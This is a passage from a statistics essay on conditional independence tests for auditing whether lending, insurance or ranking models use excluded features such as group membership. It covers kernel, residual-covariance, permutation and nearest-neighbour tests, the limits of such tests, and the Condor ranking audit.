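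Every kernel has an embedding φ, which turns a value a into a list of numbers φ(a), often infinitely long. The kernel k(a, a′) is the sum of the products of matching entries in φ(a) and φ(a′). The conditional mean embedding is the average of φ(A) among cases with the same Z. With a Gaussian kernel, this average determines the entire distribution of A given Z, including its spread and shape.

The test estimates the conditional mean embeddings of A and Y by kernel ridge regression, a flexible regression that penalises complicated functions. Subtracting the estimates from φ(Aᵢ) and φ(Yᵢ) gives each record two residuals, which are now lists of numbers. For a pair of records i and j, let Kᴬᵢⱼ be the sum of the products of matching entries in their residuals for A, and let Kʸᵢⱼ be the same for Y. The statistic averages over all pairs of different records:

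KCIₙ = 1/(n(n − 1)) · Σ k(Zᵢ, Zⱼ) · Kᴬᵢⱼ · Kʸᵢⱼ.

A pair raises the statistic if its residuals for A and its residuals for Y are either both similar or both opposed. The factor k(Zᵢ, Zⱼ) gives more weight to pairs with similar conditioning features. The computer can calculate everything from tables of kernel values, without constructing the infinite lists.

If the null hypothesis is true, n·KCIₙ approaches a weighted sum of squared standard normal variables, shifted to have mean zero. Zhang and colleagues estimate the weights from the kernel tables and draw many such sums at random. The p-value is the share of sums at least as large as the observed statistic. He and colleagues instead use a wild bootstrap. They give each record a random multiplier with mean zero, multiply each pair's contribution by both records' multipliers, and recompute the sum many times.

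This theory assumes that the auditor knows the conditional means. Zhang and colleagues also sketched a proof for estimated means, but they acknowledge a gap in it that He and colleagues found. In practice, errors in the regressions can look like dependence and cause false alarms.

With Gaussian kernels and unlimited data, KCI would detect any dependence, including the lopsided credit limits. Its computing time grows with the cube of the number of records, so a log ten times as long takes about a thousand times as long to test. Averin and colleagues describe two approximations, RCIT and RCoT, which replace the embedding with a short list of random features and whose computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of records.

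### Choosing the kernel for the conditioning features

He et al. show that GCM is nearly a special case of KCI. Suppose A and Y are single numbers and the embeddings leave them unchanged, so φ(a) = a. Each pair of data points i and j then contributes k(Zᵢ, Zⱼ)·Rᵢ·Rⱼ to KCIₙ, where R is the product of residuals from GCM. If k(Zᵢ, Zⱼ) is 1 for every pair, KCIₙ is the average of RᵢRⱼ, which estimates the square of the mean product. If k(Zᵢ, Zⱼ) is w(Zᵢ)w(Zⱼ), KCIₙ estimates the square of the mean of w(Zᵢ)Rᵢ, the mean used in weighted GCM. The match is not exact because GCM keeps the sign of the mean and divides by its standard error.

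GCM can be seen as a kernel test that treats all values of Z as equally similar. He et al. construct an example in which this choice makes the test fail. Z has a standard normal distribution, and A and Y are each a function of Z plus a residual with standard deviation τ. The correlation between the two residuals is sin(βZ), or sin(βC) in the paper's notation, so it is positive at some values of Z and negative at others. Because the distribution of Z is symmetric around zero, the positive and negative correlations cancel, and GCM cannot detect this dependence at any sample size.

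KCI can detect this dependence if its kernel for Z has a suitable lengthscale. With perfect regressions, and with the kernels for A and Y kept linear, the quantity it estimates is

KCI = ½ τ⁴ e^(−β²) · √(ℓ²/(ℓ² + 2)) · (e^(2β²/(ℓ² + 2)) − 1).

For β = 1 and τ = 1, a lengthscale of 1 gives 0.10, while 0.1 gives 0.022 and 10 gives 0.004. A short lengthscale effectively excludes nearly all pairs of records, and a long one mixes regions where the correlations have opposite signs. When the correlation changes sign faster, the best lengthscale is shorter. For β = 3, a lengthscale of 1 gives only 0.014, but 0.3 gives 0.070.

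Earlier work often reused a kernel from the regressions for this purpose. But a kernel that predicts A or Y well may be poor at detecting the dependence that remains between them. For example, a lender's approval rate may rise smoothly with income, so the regression needs a long lengthscale. If the model also approves group 0 more often in some narrow income bands and group 1 more often in others, detecting that pattern needs a short lengthscale.

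He and colleagues choose the lengthscale on a separate part of the log, by maximising the ratio of KCIₙ to its estimated standard deviation. In simulations of the sine example, lengthscales with high ratios also gave high power. However, the ratio doesn't distinguish real dependence from regression errors. If the auditor has trained the regressions on too few records, maximising it tends to select the lengthscale at which their errors look most like dependence, which makes false alarms more frequent. Learning the weights for GCM involves the same trade-off between power and false alarms.

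### Redrawing the excluded feature

The tests so far use regression to check whether A and Y are still related after accounting for Z. Conditional randomisation instead generates logs in which the null hypothesis is true and compares the real log with them. It assumes the auditor knows the distribution of A given Z. *Conditional Independence Testing Using Exchangeable Pairs* (Banerjee, 2025) explains this approach and proposes a new test based on it.

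The auditor first chooses a statistic that measures how strongly A and Y are related, and computes it on the real log. Next, the auditor redraws A for every record from its distribution given Z, without looking at Y. In the lender's log, each high-income applicant would get group 1 with a probability of 40%, and each other applicant with a probability of 60%. The redrawn feature has the right relationship with income but no further connection with the decision. The auditor recomputes the statistic and repeats the whole process B times. The p-value is

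p = (1 + number of redraws with a statistic at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1).

If 12 of 999 redraws give a statistic at least as large as the real one, p is 13/1000 = 0.013. Under the null hypothesis, the real A is one more draw from the same distribution, so the false alarm rate is correct for any number of records and any statistic, even one that uses a complicated machine-learning model. The choice of statistic affects only power. A statistic that measures the average gap between groups would miss the lender's two opposite gaps here too.

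Conditional permutation makes the same assumption but shuffles the recorded values of A instead of drawing new ones. It chooses each shuffle with probability proportional to how likely the resulting groups are given the applicants' incomes. For example, suppose a high-income applicant is in group 0 and a lower-income applicant is in group 1. Given their incomes, their actual groups have a joint probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the swapped groups have 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If these were the only two records, the procedure would leave them unchanged with probability 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69%. The partial confounder test for medical predictors builds on conditional permutation.

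Recomputing the statistic for every redraw can be expensive. Banerjee draws only one new value A′ for each record and compares the real records (A, Y, Z) with the altered ones (A′, Y, Z). In the paper's example, three normal variables each correlate at 0.8 with the other two. Once the third is known, the first two still correlate at 0.44, but a redrawn version of the first has no correlation with the second. Banerjee measures the difference between the two sets of records with a Gaussian kernel K:

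ζ = E K(V₁, V₂) + E K(V₁′, V₂′) − 2 E K(V₁, V₂′),

where V₁ and V₂ are two real records and V₁′ and V₂′ are their altered versions. The first two terms measure similarity within each set and the third measures similarity between the sets, so ζ is zero if the sets have the same distribution and positive otherwise. Real and altered records are interchangeable under the null hypothesis, which lets the test find its p-value by resampling without drawing further values.

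The assumption that the auditor knows the distribution of A given Z is realistic in a clinical trial, where researchers assign treatments with known probabilities. An auditor of a lending model usually has to estimate this distribution, but can do so from data that doesn't include the model's outputs. For example, the auditor could use a large survey that records income and group membership, if its respondents resemble the lender's applicants. If the estimate is wrong, the redrawn logs differ from the real log even when the model ignores A, and the test can raise false alarms.

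### Shuffling among similar cases

When Z takes only a few values, the auditor doesn't need to estimate any distribution. Records with the same Z form a stratum, and under the null hypothesis, every way of assigning a stratum's recorded A values to its records is equally likely. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (Chen, Hore and Barber, 2026) defines the p-value as the share of these within-stratum permutations for which the statistic is at least as large as in the real log.

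Suppose a log contains four high-income and four lower-income applicants, with two from each group at each income level. The lender approves all four members of group 0 and refuses all four members of group 1. The group labels can be arranged in 6 ways within each income level, or 36 ways in total. If the test statistic is the number of approvals in group 0, only the real arrangement reaches four, so p is 1/36, or about 0.028. This p-value is exact and requires no assumption about how income affects the decision. It assumes only that the records are independent draws from one population.

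Auditors with larger tables often use a chi-squared test instead. It takes the difference between each cell's count and the count expected if A and Y were independent within each stratum, squares it, divides it by the expected count, and adds up the results. Like the permutation test, it loses power when there are many strata. In the earlier case, the lender approved 72% of group 1 at high incomes instead of 80%. If the 1,000 logged applicants match the model's approval rates exactly, the statistic is 4.31, all from the high-income stratum. Testing that stratum alone would give p = 0.04, but testing both gives p = 0.12, because chance differences in the second stratum could also raise the statistic. With dozens of features to hold fixed, most strata would be too small to contribute any evidence.

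Continuous features such as exact income rarely repeat, so most strata contain only one record and leave nothing to shuffle. The auditor can group similar values into bins and shuffle within each bin, but the test then holds the bin fixed instead of the income. It is valid only if A or Y hardly varies with income inside a bin. Narrower bins reduce this error but contain fewer records. Shah and Peters prove that, when Z is continuous, no test can limit false alarms for every possible distribution and still have power.

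Chen and colleagues let the bins depend on the recorded values of Z, and show that bins can be as small as two records. The auditor could sort applicants by income and pair each one with the next. Among pairs whose applicants belong to different groups and get different decisions, the auditor counts how often the approved applicant is from group 0. If the model ignores group and incomes within pairs are close enough, the approved applicant is about equally likely to be from either group. With 40 such pairs, the probability that 27 or more of the approved applicants are from group 0 would then be 0.019. If the distribution of A and Y changes smoothly with Z, using pairs reduces power by at most a constant factor compared with the best possible test.

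### Counting neighbours

Shuffling among similar cases also provides the p-value for a test with a more general statistic, conditional mutual information. This is the expected value of

log [ p(A, Y | Z) / ( p(A | Z) · p(Y | Z) ) ],

where p denotes probability density. It is zero if A and Y are independent given Z and positive otherwise. Runge (2017), in *Conditional independence testing based on a nearest-neighbor estimator of conditional mutual information*, estimates it by counting records that lie close to one another, which avoids estimating the densities themselves.

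After replacing every value by its rank, so that all variables have the same scale, the method works as follows:

1. For each record i, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, where the distance between two records is the largest difference between them in any variable.
2. Count the records within that distance in Z alone (k_Z), in A and Z together (k_AZ), and in Y and Z together (k_YZ).
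3. Average ψ(k) + ψ(k_Z) − ψ(k_AZ) − ψ(k_YZ) over all records, where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large counts.

Suppose that k is 10 and that 100 records are close to an applicant in income. Of those, 40 also have a similar A and 25 have a similar Y. If A and Y were independent given income, we would expect 100 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 10 records to be similar in both. That matches k, so the applicant contributes roughly log 1 = 0. If only 20 had a similar A, we would expect 5 to be similar in both. The actual number would still be 10, twice as many, so the contribution would be about log 2, or 0.69.

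Nobody has derived the distribution of this estimate under the null hypothesis for samples of realistic size. Runge therefore gives each record the value of A from one of its nearest neighbours in Z, avoiding repeats where possible, and recomputes the estimate. This shuffle is repeated, for example 1,000 times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles that give an estimate at least as large as the original. Shuffling among 5 to 10 neighbours worked well in Runge's simulations. Shuffling among all records would break the link between A and Z and cause false alarms. Shuffling among only two or three neighbours reduces power because too many records keep nearly their original value of A. Runge suggests setting k, which is used in the estimate itself, to between 10% and 20% of the number of records.

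The neighbourhoods are smaller where records are dense and larger where they are sparse, so one setting can suit both common and rare incomes. KCI uses the same lengthscale everywhere. In Runge's simulations, the nearest-neighbour test was at least as powerful as several kernel tests, especially when the dependence was highly nonlinear.

The nearest-neighbour test is weaker when it conditions on many features. With n records and d conditioning features, the typical distance to the nearest record shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/d). With ten features, halving that distance takes 1,024 times as many records. An applicant's nearest neighbours may therefore be quite dissimilar to the applicant, which affects both the estimate and the shuffles.

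Nearest-neighbour methods can also approximate the distribution of A given Z when it is unknown, so that conditional randomisation can be used. *Nearest-Neighbor Sampling Based Conditional Independence Testing* (2023) redraws each record's A from the record with the closest Z. Its test statistic is an estimate of conditional mutual information, based on the identity I(A; Y | Z) = I(A; Y, Z) − I(A; Z), where I(A; Z) measures how much information Z gives about A. It estimates both terms on the right with trained classifiers instead of neighbour counts.

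### Choosing a test

Software influences which of these tests people run. In their August 2026 survey, Averin and colleagues compared seven causal discovery libraries in R and Python. All seven offer partial correlation and a test for categorical tables, and most workflows for continuous data use Fisher's z-test by default. Only two have kernel tests, and only one has a nearest-neighbour test. None includes GCM, which has its own R package. An auditor who accepts the defaults is therefore likely to run a test that assumes linear relationships on the output of a nonlinear model.

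Averin and colleagues also rate the families by how much data they need. Partial correlation can work with small samples, kernel tests need moderate to large ones, and nearest-neighbour tests need large ones. The table combines their ratings of each family's computational demands and assumptions with the properties described above.

| Test | Suitable data | Main assumption | Computing cost | What it can miss |
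|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial correlation | Continuous | Linear relationships and normal distributions | Very low | Nonlinear dependence |
| Permutation within strata | Any A and Y; Z with few distinct values | Independent records | One recalculation per shuffle | Whatever the chosen statistic misses; almost everything if strata are tiny |
| Residual covariance (GCM) | Numbers or coded categories; any Z that a regression can use | Accurate regressions of A and Y on Z | Two regressions | Covariance that averages to zero over Z |
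| Weighted GCM | As for GCM | As for GCM | Two regressions with fixed weights, five with estimated ones | Dependence with zero covariance at every Z |
| Projected covariance (PCM) | Numerical or yes-or-no Y; any A and Z | Accurate regressions | Five regressions per split | Differences that leave the average output unchanged |
| Kernel test (KCI) | Mainly continuous; other types with special kernels | Accurate kernel regressions | Grows with n³; roughly with n for RCIT and RCoT | Dependence at a scale that the kernels do not suit |
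| Conditional randomisation | Any | Known distribution of A given Z | One recalculation per redraw | Whatever the chosen statistic misses |
| Nearest-neighbour mutual information | Continuous; extensions for mixed data | A and Y vary little among neighbours in Z | Roughly n log n per shuffle | Weak dependence when Z has many features |

Many audits concern a yes-or-no decision and a yes-or-no excluded feature, such as approval and sex. In that case, the only possible dependence is a gap in approval rates at some values of Z, which weighted GCM with estimated weights or PCM can find with less computation than a kernel test. KCI and the nearest-neighbour test are more useful for scores, whose distributions may differ between groups in spread or shape.

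The auditor should choose a test before seeing any results. Someone who runs five independent tests at the 0.05 threshold and reports the smallest p-value has a 23% chance of a false alarm, even if each test alone has a false alarm rate of exactly 5%. Tests run on the same records aren't independent, so the actual figure would differ, but it would still exceed 5% unless the tests always agreed.

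## Why no test controls false alarms in every case

Each test that limits false alarms relies on an assumption, such as accurate regressions or a known distribution of A given Z. Shah and Peters prove that some such assumption is unavoidable if the conditioning features are continuous.

### The theorem

Suppose A, Y and Z have a joint probability density. For any number of records n and any threshold α between 0 and 1, if a test rejects with probability at most α under every such distribution in which Y ⊥ A | Z, then it also rejects with probability at most α under every such distribution in which Y depends on A given Z.

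An auditor could do as well as the best such test by ignoring the log and rejecting at random 5% of the time. A longer log doesn't help, and neither does knowing that every variable lies within some fixed range. The proof also covers yes-or-no variables such as group and approval, because only Z needs to be continuous. Ordinary independence is much easier to test, since the auditor can shuffle A across all the records and get an exact false alarm rate.

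He and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example. Let Z have a standard normal distribution, and let D be the digit in its thirtieth decimal place, which nobody would think to check. A is D plus standard normal noise, and Y is D plus separate noise. A and Y have a correlation of 0.89. But Z determines D, so A gives no further information about Y once Z is known exactly, and the null hypothesis of conditional independence is true.

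In a second hypothetical population, D is a random digit unrelated to Z, and A and Y really are dependent given Z. The two logs would look the same, because computers normally store numbers to about 16 significant digits. A test must therefore raise false alarms in the first population as often as it detects the dependence in the second.

The proof takes any distribution that violates the null hypothesis and constructs a nearly identical one that satisfies it. Suppose a test detects that a lender's model uses group membership. Shah and Peters would alter each applicant's income slightly so that its last digits encode the applicant's group. The group can then be read from the exact income, so A adds no information and the null hypothesis holds. The records have hardly changed, so the test still rejects about as often as before. A test could check one particular decimal place for a code, but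 a code can be hidden in many places, and Shah and Peters show that every test misses at least one of them.

Not every dependent distribution is almost identical to an independent one. Shah and Peters construct a dependent distribution that differs from every independent one by at least 1/24 in the probability of some event. This difference doesn't give the auditor a test, because the event varies from one independent distribution to the next and the auditor has to fix a single rejection rule.

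The same failure occurs without hidden digits. Shah and Peters set A and Y each equal to exp(−Z²/2)·sin(aZ) plus independent noise, so both follow the same wave, which oscillates faster as a increases. They ran their residual covariance test (GCM) with boosted regression trees at the 0.05 threshold. At each of three sample sizes (100, 1,000 and 10,000 records), a large enough a pushed the false alarm rate above 5%.

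### Weaker guarantees

Most tests in use have a weaker guarantee. For each distribution that satisfies the null hypothesis, the false alarm rate eventually falls to α or below as the log grows. The required log length depends on the distribution and has no upper limit. The t-test, which checks whether an average is zero, has this kind of guarantee for data with finite variance, and with enough data it detects any nonzero average.

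*Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) proves that no conditional independence test can match this. For any test with the weaker guarantee, and any margin ε above zero, there is a dependent distribution under which the test's power stays at or below α + ε in the long run. This is true even if all the dependent distributions have smooth densities. Györfi and Walk published a test in 2012 that seemed to detect every dependence, but their proof contained an error.

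The weaker guarantee does leave room for useful tests. Let Δ be a measure of conditional dependence that runs from 0 to 1 and is zero only under independence. Sutherland constructs a test whose probability of rejecting approaches

α + (1 − α) · min(1, Δ/δ),

where the auditor chooses δ. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the test eventually detects every dependence of 0.1 or more, and it rejects 24% of the time when Δ is 0.02. The auditor could try to catch weaker effects by lowering δ towards zero as the log grows. But then there is a distribution satisfying the null hypothesis under which the false alarm rate keeps returning to nearly 100%. An auditor can therefore look for effects above a chosen size, but cannot look for every effect.

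Chen and colleagues calculate how much an assumption about smoothness buys for their permutation tests. If the auditor pairs applicants with similar incomes and shuffles group membership within pairs, the false alarm rate is at most α plus

4 · Σ (difference in the distribution of A) · (difference in the distribution of Y),

where the sum runs over all pairs. For yes-or-no variables, the differences are simply differences in probability. Suppose that 1,000 applicants form 500 pairs, and that within each pair the chance of belonging to group 1 differs by half a percentage point, as does the chance of approval. The sum adds 4 × 500 × 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.05, so a test at the 0.05 threshold has a false alarm rate of at most 10%. If both differences were a tenth of a percentage point, the excess would be at most 0.002.

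For continuous income, the average product of these differences shrinks to zero as the log grows, whatever the distribution. But Chen and colleagues prove that it can shrink arbitrarily slowly, so the auditor needs outside knowledge of how smoothly group membership or approval varies with income. In one of their simulations, A and Y followed the same cubic curve in Z. With small samples, the largest bins gave false alarm rates close to 100%, even though such bins are safe in theory as the sample grows.

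### Regression errors that look like dependence

Real variables such as income don't hide information in their thirtieth decimal place, so the theorem doesn't explain why these tests so often fail on ordinary data. He et al. trace the failures of kernel and residual covariance tests to errors in the regressions.

For example, suppose an auditor's regressions are too inflexible to follow how approval and group membership vary with income. At half of the incomes, 45% of applicants belong to group 1 and the deployed model approves 40%. At the other half, 55% belong to group 1 and the model approves 60%. Both regressions predict 50% for everyone, so the group regression is off by 5 percentage points and the approval regression by 10. Both predictions are too high at the first half of incomes and too low at the second. The mean product of residuals should be zero because the model ignores group,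 but it is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005.

Maia Polo, Sun and Banerjee (2023), in *Conditional independence testing under misspecified inductive biases*, work out what such errors do to GCM. If the auditor trains the regressions on separate data, the test statistic T is approximately normal with variance 1 and mean √n · Ω/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the products and

Ω = E[Cov(A, Y | Z)] + E[(error in predicting A) · (error in predicting Y)].

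The first term is zero if the null hypothesis is true. In the example, the second is 0.005 and σ is 0.25. The false alarm rate therefore depends on how many records the auditor tests:

| Records tested | Mean of T | False alarm rate at the 0.05 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 52% |
| 100,000 | 6.3 | nearly 100% |

More data makes a false alarm almost certain here, because the regression errors stay fixed while the test becomes more sensitive. The kernel test (KCI) also ends up rejecting almost surely, because its statistic settles near a positive constant while its rejection threshold shrinks in proportion to 1/n. To avoid this, an auditor with a longer log must also train more accurate regressions.

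For GCM, one accurate regression is enough, because it makes the second term of Ω zero.

In a simulation with three conditioning features, He and colleagues measured KCI's false alarm rate, using 200 records to train the regressions and another 200 for the test. At the 0.05 threshold, the rate was 0.21 when A and Y depended on the same conditioning feature and 0.10 when they depended on different ones. Each rate comes from 100 runs, so it could be off by several percentage points. The first case is more typical of audits, since auditors hold income fixed because it is related to both group and approval.

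He and colleagues also ran a simpler simulation with one conditioning feature, training on either 200 or 1,000 records and again testing on 200. With 200 training records, the false alarm rate rose sharply for some lengthscales of the kernel for Z, but with 1,000 it stayed under control at every lengthscale they tried.

Sample splitting (training the regressions on one part of the log and testing on another) does not solve the problem. It prevents the regressions from fitting chance patterns in the test records, but the errors that matter here are functions of Z, so they carry over to any new record with the same Z. Two regressions that smooth too much will miss the same bends, even if trained on separate data. Splitting also leaves fewer records for training. Shah and Peters usually recommend running GCM without a split, because the regressions then tend to have smaller errors on the records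 being tested.

A test on photographs shows how much the choice of regression can matter. Earlier researchers tested whether a region of the face, such as the eyes, helps predict a person's age once the rest of the picture is known. They used a neural network pretrained on a large image collection, and their p-values stayed above 0.05. When He et al. trained the same network from scratch on the same photographs, it predicted age less accurately and the p-values fell for every region.

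False alarms also depend on how the regression is trained, even when its type is right. Maia Polo and colleagues simulated a log with 500 conditioning features, of which five affected A and five others affected Y, all linearly, so a linear regression could represent the true relationships. They trained linear regressions on 250 records in two ways. Lasso regression, which sets most coefficients to zero, tended to find those relationships and kept false alarms reasonably close to the nominal 10%. The other method, which fits the training records exactly with the smallest possible coefficients, tended not to find them and made the test invalid most of the time.

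Maia Polo and colleagues also propose a test that tolerates some error in the estimated distribution of A given Z. It trains a model to predict Y from A and Z, and averages that model's predictions over the estimated distribution. It rejects the null hypothesis if the original model predicts better than the averaged one. Under the null hypothesis, any reliance on A is a mistake, and averaging removes it. The original model therefore tends to predict worse than the averaged one, so moderate errors in the estimated distribution need not cause a false alarm. In exchange, the test was slightly less powerful than conditional permutation in simulations.

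They tried the test on car insurance prices that ProPublica had collected in four US states, to see whether prices differed between minority and other ZIP codes with the same risk. To measure false alarms, they sorted risk into 20 levels and shuffled prices among ZIP codes at the same level, which makes the null hypothesis true. At a threshold of 0.10, their test and a variant of it controlled false alarms better than the alternatives. With the real prices, every test gave the strongest evidence of discrimination in Illinois, followed by Texas, Missouri and California.

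An auditor can use the same shuffle to check a test on almost any log. If the test rejects on far more than 5% of shuffled logs at the 0.05 threshold, a rejection on the real log is weak evidence that the model uses the feature.

### When the cells are nearly empty

Shah and Peters's theorem applies to continuous conditioning features. The features in a real log are arguably all discrete, since even incomes are recorded to the nearest pound or penny. The exact permutation test would then apply, but it only compares applicants who match on every feature, and few do.

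Twenty yes-or-no conditioning features create 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 cells. If every combination were equally common, a log of 10,000 applicants would contain only about 48 pairs in the same cell. A pair is informative only if its applicants belong to different groups and get different decisions. With two equal groups and a 50% approval rate, this leaves about 12 pairs. Real features are correlated, so more applicants would match. But most matches would be among the most common types of applicant, so the test could miss discrimination against unusual applicants.

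The auditor can pool data from similar applicants by merging cells or fitting a regression. Either choice brings back the assumption that applicants with similar records have similar chances of approval and of belonging to each group.

### What a pass rules out

The exact test on 12 pairs would nearly always pass, whether or not the model used group membership. Reporting only "no significant dependence" hides this. An interval for the size of the effect is more informative, and GCM provides one with no further computation. Shah and Peters prove that, if the regressions are accurate enough, an approximate 95% interval for the average conditional covariance is

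R̄ ± 1.96 · s/√n,

where R̄ is the mean product of residuals and s is the standard deviation of the products.

For a yes-or-no A, the covariance at a given Z is the gap in average output between the groups multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the share of cases in group 1. In the original lender example, p is 0.4 or 0.6, so p(1 − p) is 0.24 at both income levels. The variance of approval is 0.16 at both, so s is √(0.24 × 0.16), or 0.196. If R̄ is exactly zero, the interval for the covariance with 1,000 applicants is ±0.012. Dividing by 0.24 gives ±5 percentage points for the average approval gap. The interval for the gap narrows to ±1.6 points with 10,000 applicants and ±0.5 points with 100,000.

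All three logs would produce a pass, but only the last one shows that any average gap is tiny. A regulator could decide in advance that gaps below two percentage points are tolerable, and clear the model only if the whole interval lies between −2 and +2. If the lender's model ignored group, the log would need about 17,500 applicants for the model to have an 80% chance of being cleared. This rule makes a model less likely to pass when the log is short, which is the reverse of what happens under the usual rule.

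Like GCM, the interval can miss opposite gaps at different incomes because they cancel out. The auditor should therefore compute separate intervals for parts of the population where a gap would matter. Regression errors also shift the interval, so a longer log narrows it around the wrong value.

For permutation tests, Chen and colleagues provide a formula for power instead. It assumes that A and Y are each a function of Z plus normally distributed noise, part of which they share. In bins of m records, the power of a one-sided test at the 0.05 threshold is approximately

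Φ(−1.645 + √((m − 1)/m) · √n · ρ/√(1 + ρ²)),

where ρ is the correlation between A and Y given Z, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With pairs (m = 2), 1,000 records give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.11, and 10,000 records give the same chance for 0.035.

### Learning how the excluded feature is distributed

The impossibility theorem does not apply if the auditor knows the distribution of A given Z. The proof alters incomes so that their last digits determine group membership, and an auditor who knows how likely each group is at each income can rule this out. Sutherland notes that conditional randomisation can then control false alarms and still detect any fixed dependence with enough data.

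Auditors usually have to estimate this distribution, and records without outputs can help. In a simulation by Maia Polo and colleagues with 40 conditioning features and 800 complete training records, a version of their test raised too many false alarms. Adding up to 1,000 records without outputs brought the false alarm rate under control.

Population records such as a census are large, but they are suitable only if they contain the same conditioning features as the log, defined in the same way. A census may be enough to estimate the distribution of sex given age, region and occupation. But it is unlikely to include credit histories, and a credit bureau that has them may not record people's religion.

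Second, at each value of Z, each group's share of applicants must match its share of the population. Suppose group 1 makes up 40% of people with high incomes but only 30% of high-income applicants, because many of its members expect a refusal and never apply. An auditor who redraws these applicants' groups with a 40% probability of group 1 will put too many of them in group 1. If the test statistic is the number of approved applicants in group 1, the real log will have fewer than the redrawn ones even when the model ignores group, and the test will raise a false alarm. In the simulations by Maia Polo and colleagues, conditional randomisation was the most sensitive to errors in the distribution used to redraw groups, and conditional permutation was the least.

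A company's own older applications are often a better source because they come from people who chose to apply to the same company. It doesn't matter if a different model or a human officer decided them. The auditor still needs to check that the mix of applicants has not changed, for instance because of a new advertising campaign.

### Many features and repeated audits

A model may have to ignore several features. If an auditor tests 20 of them at the 0.05 threshold, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. The auditor then flags a feature only if its p-value is below 0.0025, so for GCM, |T| must exceed about 3.02 instead of 1.96.

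This is stricter than necessary when the tests' errors are correlated, as they may be if the excluded features are closely related. Shah and Peters's method for a feature with many categories simulates how large the biggest |T| tends to be by chance, and it also works for several features or outputs at once. For 20 features, the threshold ranges from 1.96 if the statistics always agree to about 3.02 if they are independent.

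A stricter threshold doesn't fix a test with poor regressions. In the example with the stiff regressions and 10,000 records, lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0025 reduces the false alarm rate from 52% to 15%. The actual rate is then about sixty times the nominal rate, up from ten times.

An auditor who tests a new month of records every month at the 0.05 threshold has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm within a year, even if the model never uses the excluded feature. Dividing the threshold by 12 would limit that chance to 5%. If the audits have no planned end, the auditor can start at 0.025 and halve the threshold each time. The thresholds then add up to no more than 0.05, but later audits soon have little power. It may be better to limit the chance of a false alarm in each year and accept that a model in use for decades will probably trigger a false alarm at some point.

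An auditor who adds each month's records to a single growing log should retrain the regressions each time. If their errors don't shrink as the log grows, the test will eventually reject even when the model ignores the feature. The auditor should also repeat the check on shuffled outputs before trusting a new alarm.

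## Holding legitimate qualifications fixed: rankings and decisions about people

An auditor of decisions about people usually wants to hold fixed the features that ought to matter, such as exam results for a job or past accidents for an insurance policy. Let Z be a declared list of these legitimate features. The null hypothesis Y ⊥ A | Z means that people with the same qualifications get the same distribution of outputs whichever group they belong to. Ritov, Sun and Zhao named this condition conditional parity in 2017. The earlier analysis of car insurance prices tested conditional parity with risk as the only legitimate feature.

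The requirements of conditional parity depend on the list of legitimate qualifications. If the list is empty, the groups must have equal results overall. If it contains every input of the model and positivity holds, conditional parity rules out only direct influence, by Proposition 6.

*Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* measures the size of a violation with statistical distances between the groups' outputs. The simplest is the average amount one group's scores would have to move to match the other's. If applicants with a given exam result score 60, 70 and 80 in group 0 and 57, 67 and 77 in group 1, the distance is 3 points. Conditional parity is hardest to achieve when Z has many levels or the outputs are continuous.

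### Condor

Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing for Demographic Bias in Opaque Rankings*, propose a test for rankings that they call Condor. It needs each person's legitimate features, excluded features and position, but no query access and no underlying scores. With n people, it works as follows:

1. Compute three n × n tables of kernel similarities: K_Z for the legitimate features, K_A for the excluded ones and K_Y for positions in the ranking.
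2. Remove what Z predicts. Compute M = I − K_Z(K_Z + nεI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix and ε is 0.001 by default. Then replace K_A by K̃_A = M K_A M and K_Y by K̃_Y = M K_Y M. This is kernel ridge regression, which the kernel test (KCI) also uses.
3. Turn each table of residual similarities into distances: Dᵢⱼ = K̃ᵢᵢ + K̃ⱼⱼ − 2K̃ᵢⱼ.
4. Centre both tables of distances so that every row and column averages zero.
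5. Compute the distance correlation between the centred tables, Dᴬ and Dʸ:

score = Σ Dᴬᵢⱼ Dʸᵢⱼ / √( Σ (Dᴬᵢⱼ)² · Σ (Dʸᵢⱼ)² ).

The score runs from 0 to 1. It is high if people who differ in their excluded features also differ in their positions, after removing what Z predicts from both. Under conditional independence, the score for the whole population is zero. Scores from different datasets are not comparable, so Ferrara and colleagues base the verdict on a p-value.

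The p-value comes from conditional randomisation, which redraws A 1,000 times from a fitted model of A given Z, such as a logistic regression. This suits rankings well because the ranking stays fixed and only A changes. Many other tests assume independent records, which rankings violate because one applicant's position depends on everyone else's. A poor model of A given Z can cause false alarms, and the test is slow because every redraw requires multiplying n × n matrices again.

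Condor is closer to KCI than its description suggests, because its score is the KCI statistic, as Ferrara and colleagues write it, after normalisation. In step 3, K̃ᵢᵢ is constant along each row and K̃ⱼⱼ along each column, so the centring in step 4 removes both. This leaves −2 times the centred table of residual similarities, and the factor −2 cancels in step 5. On these formulas, the two tests differ only in how they obtain a p-value. The same formulas appear in Ferrara's doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), which includes the paper.

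The formulas also leave out the factor k(Zᵢ, Zⱼ), which in the full kernel test gives more weight to pairs of people with similar legitimate features. Without it, Condor shares the weakness of the residual covariance test (GCM). Its population score is exactly zero for the earlier lending model with opposite gaps at high and other incomes. The proof that the score rises when a ranking begins to depend on A excludes such cases by assumption.

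### Tests on synthetic rankings

Ferrara and colleagues first tried Condor on synthetic groups of 1,000 people. They drew each person's excluded features A around one of five cluster centres, and drew unrelated talents T in the same way. They then set

Z = γT + (1 − γ)A′ + noise,

where A′ is a version of A with as many columns as Z, and ranked people by

(1 − β) · (score from Z) + β · (score from A) + noise.

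A higher β therefore means more direct influence. In one version each person had five legitimate features and two excluded ones, and in the other each had ten legitimate and five excluded.

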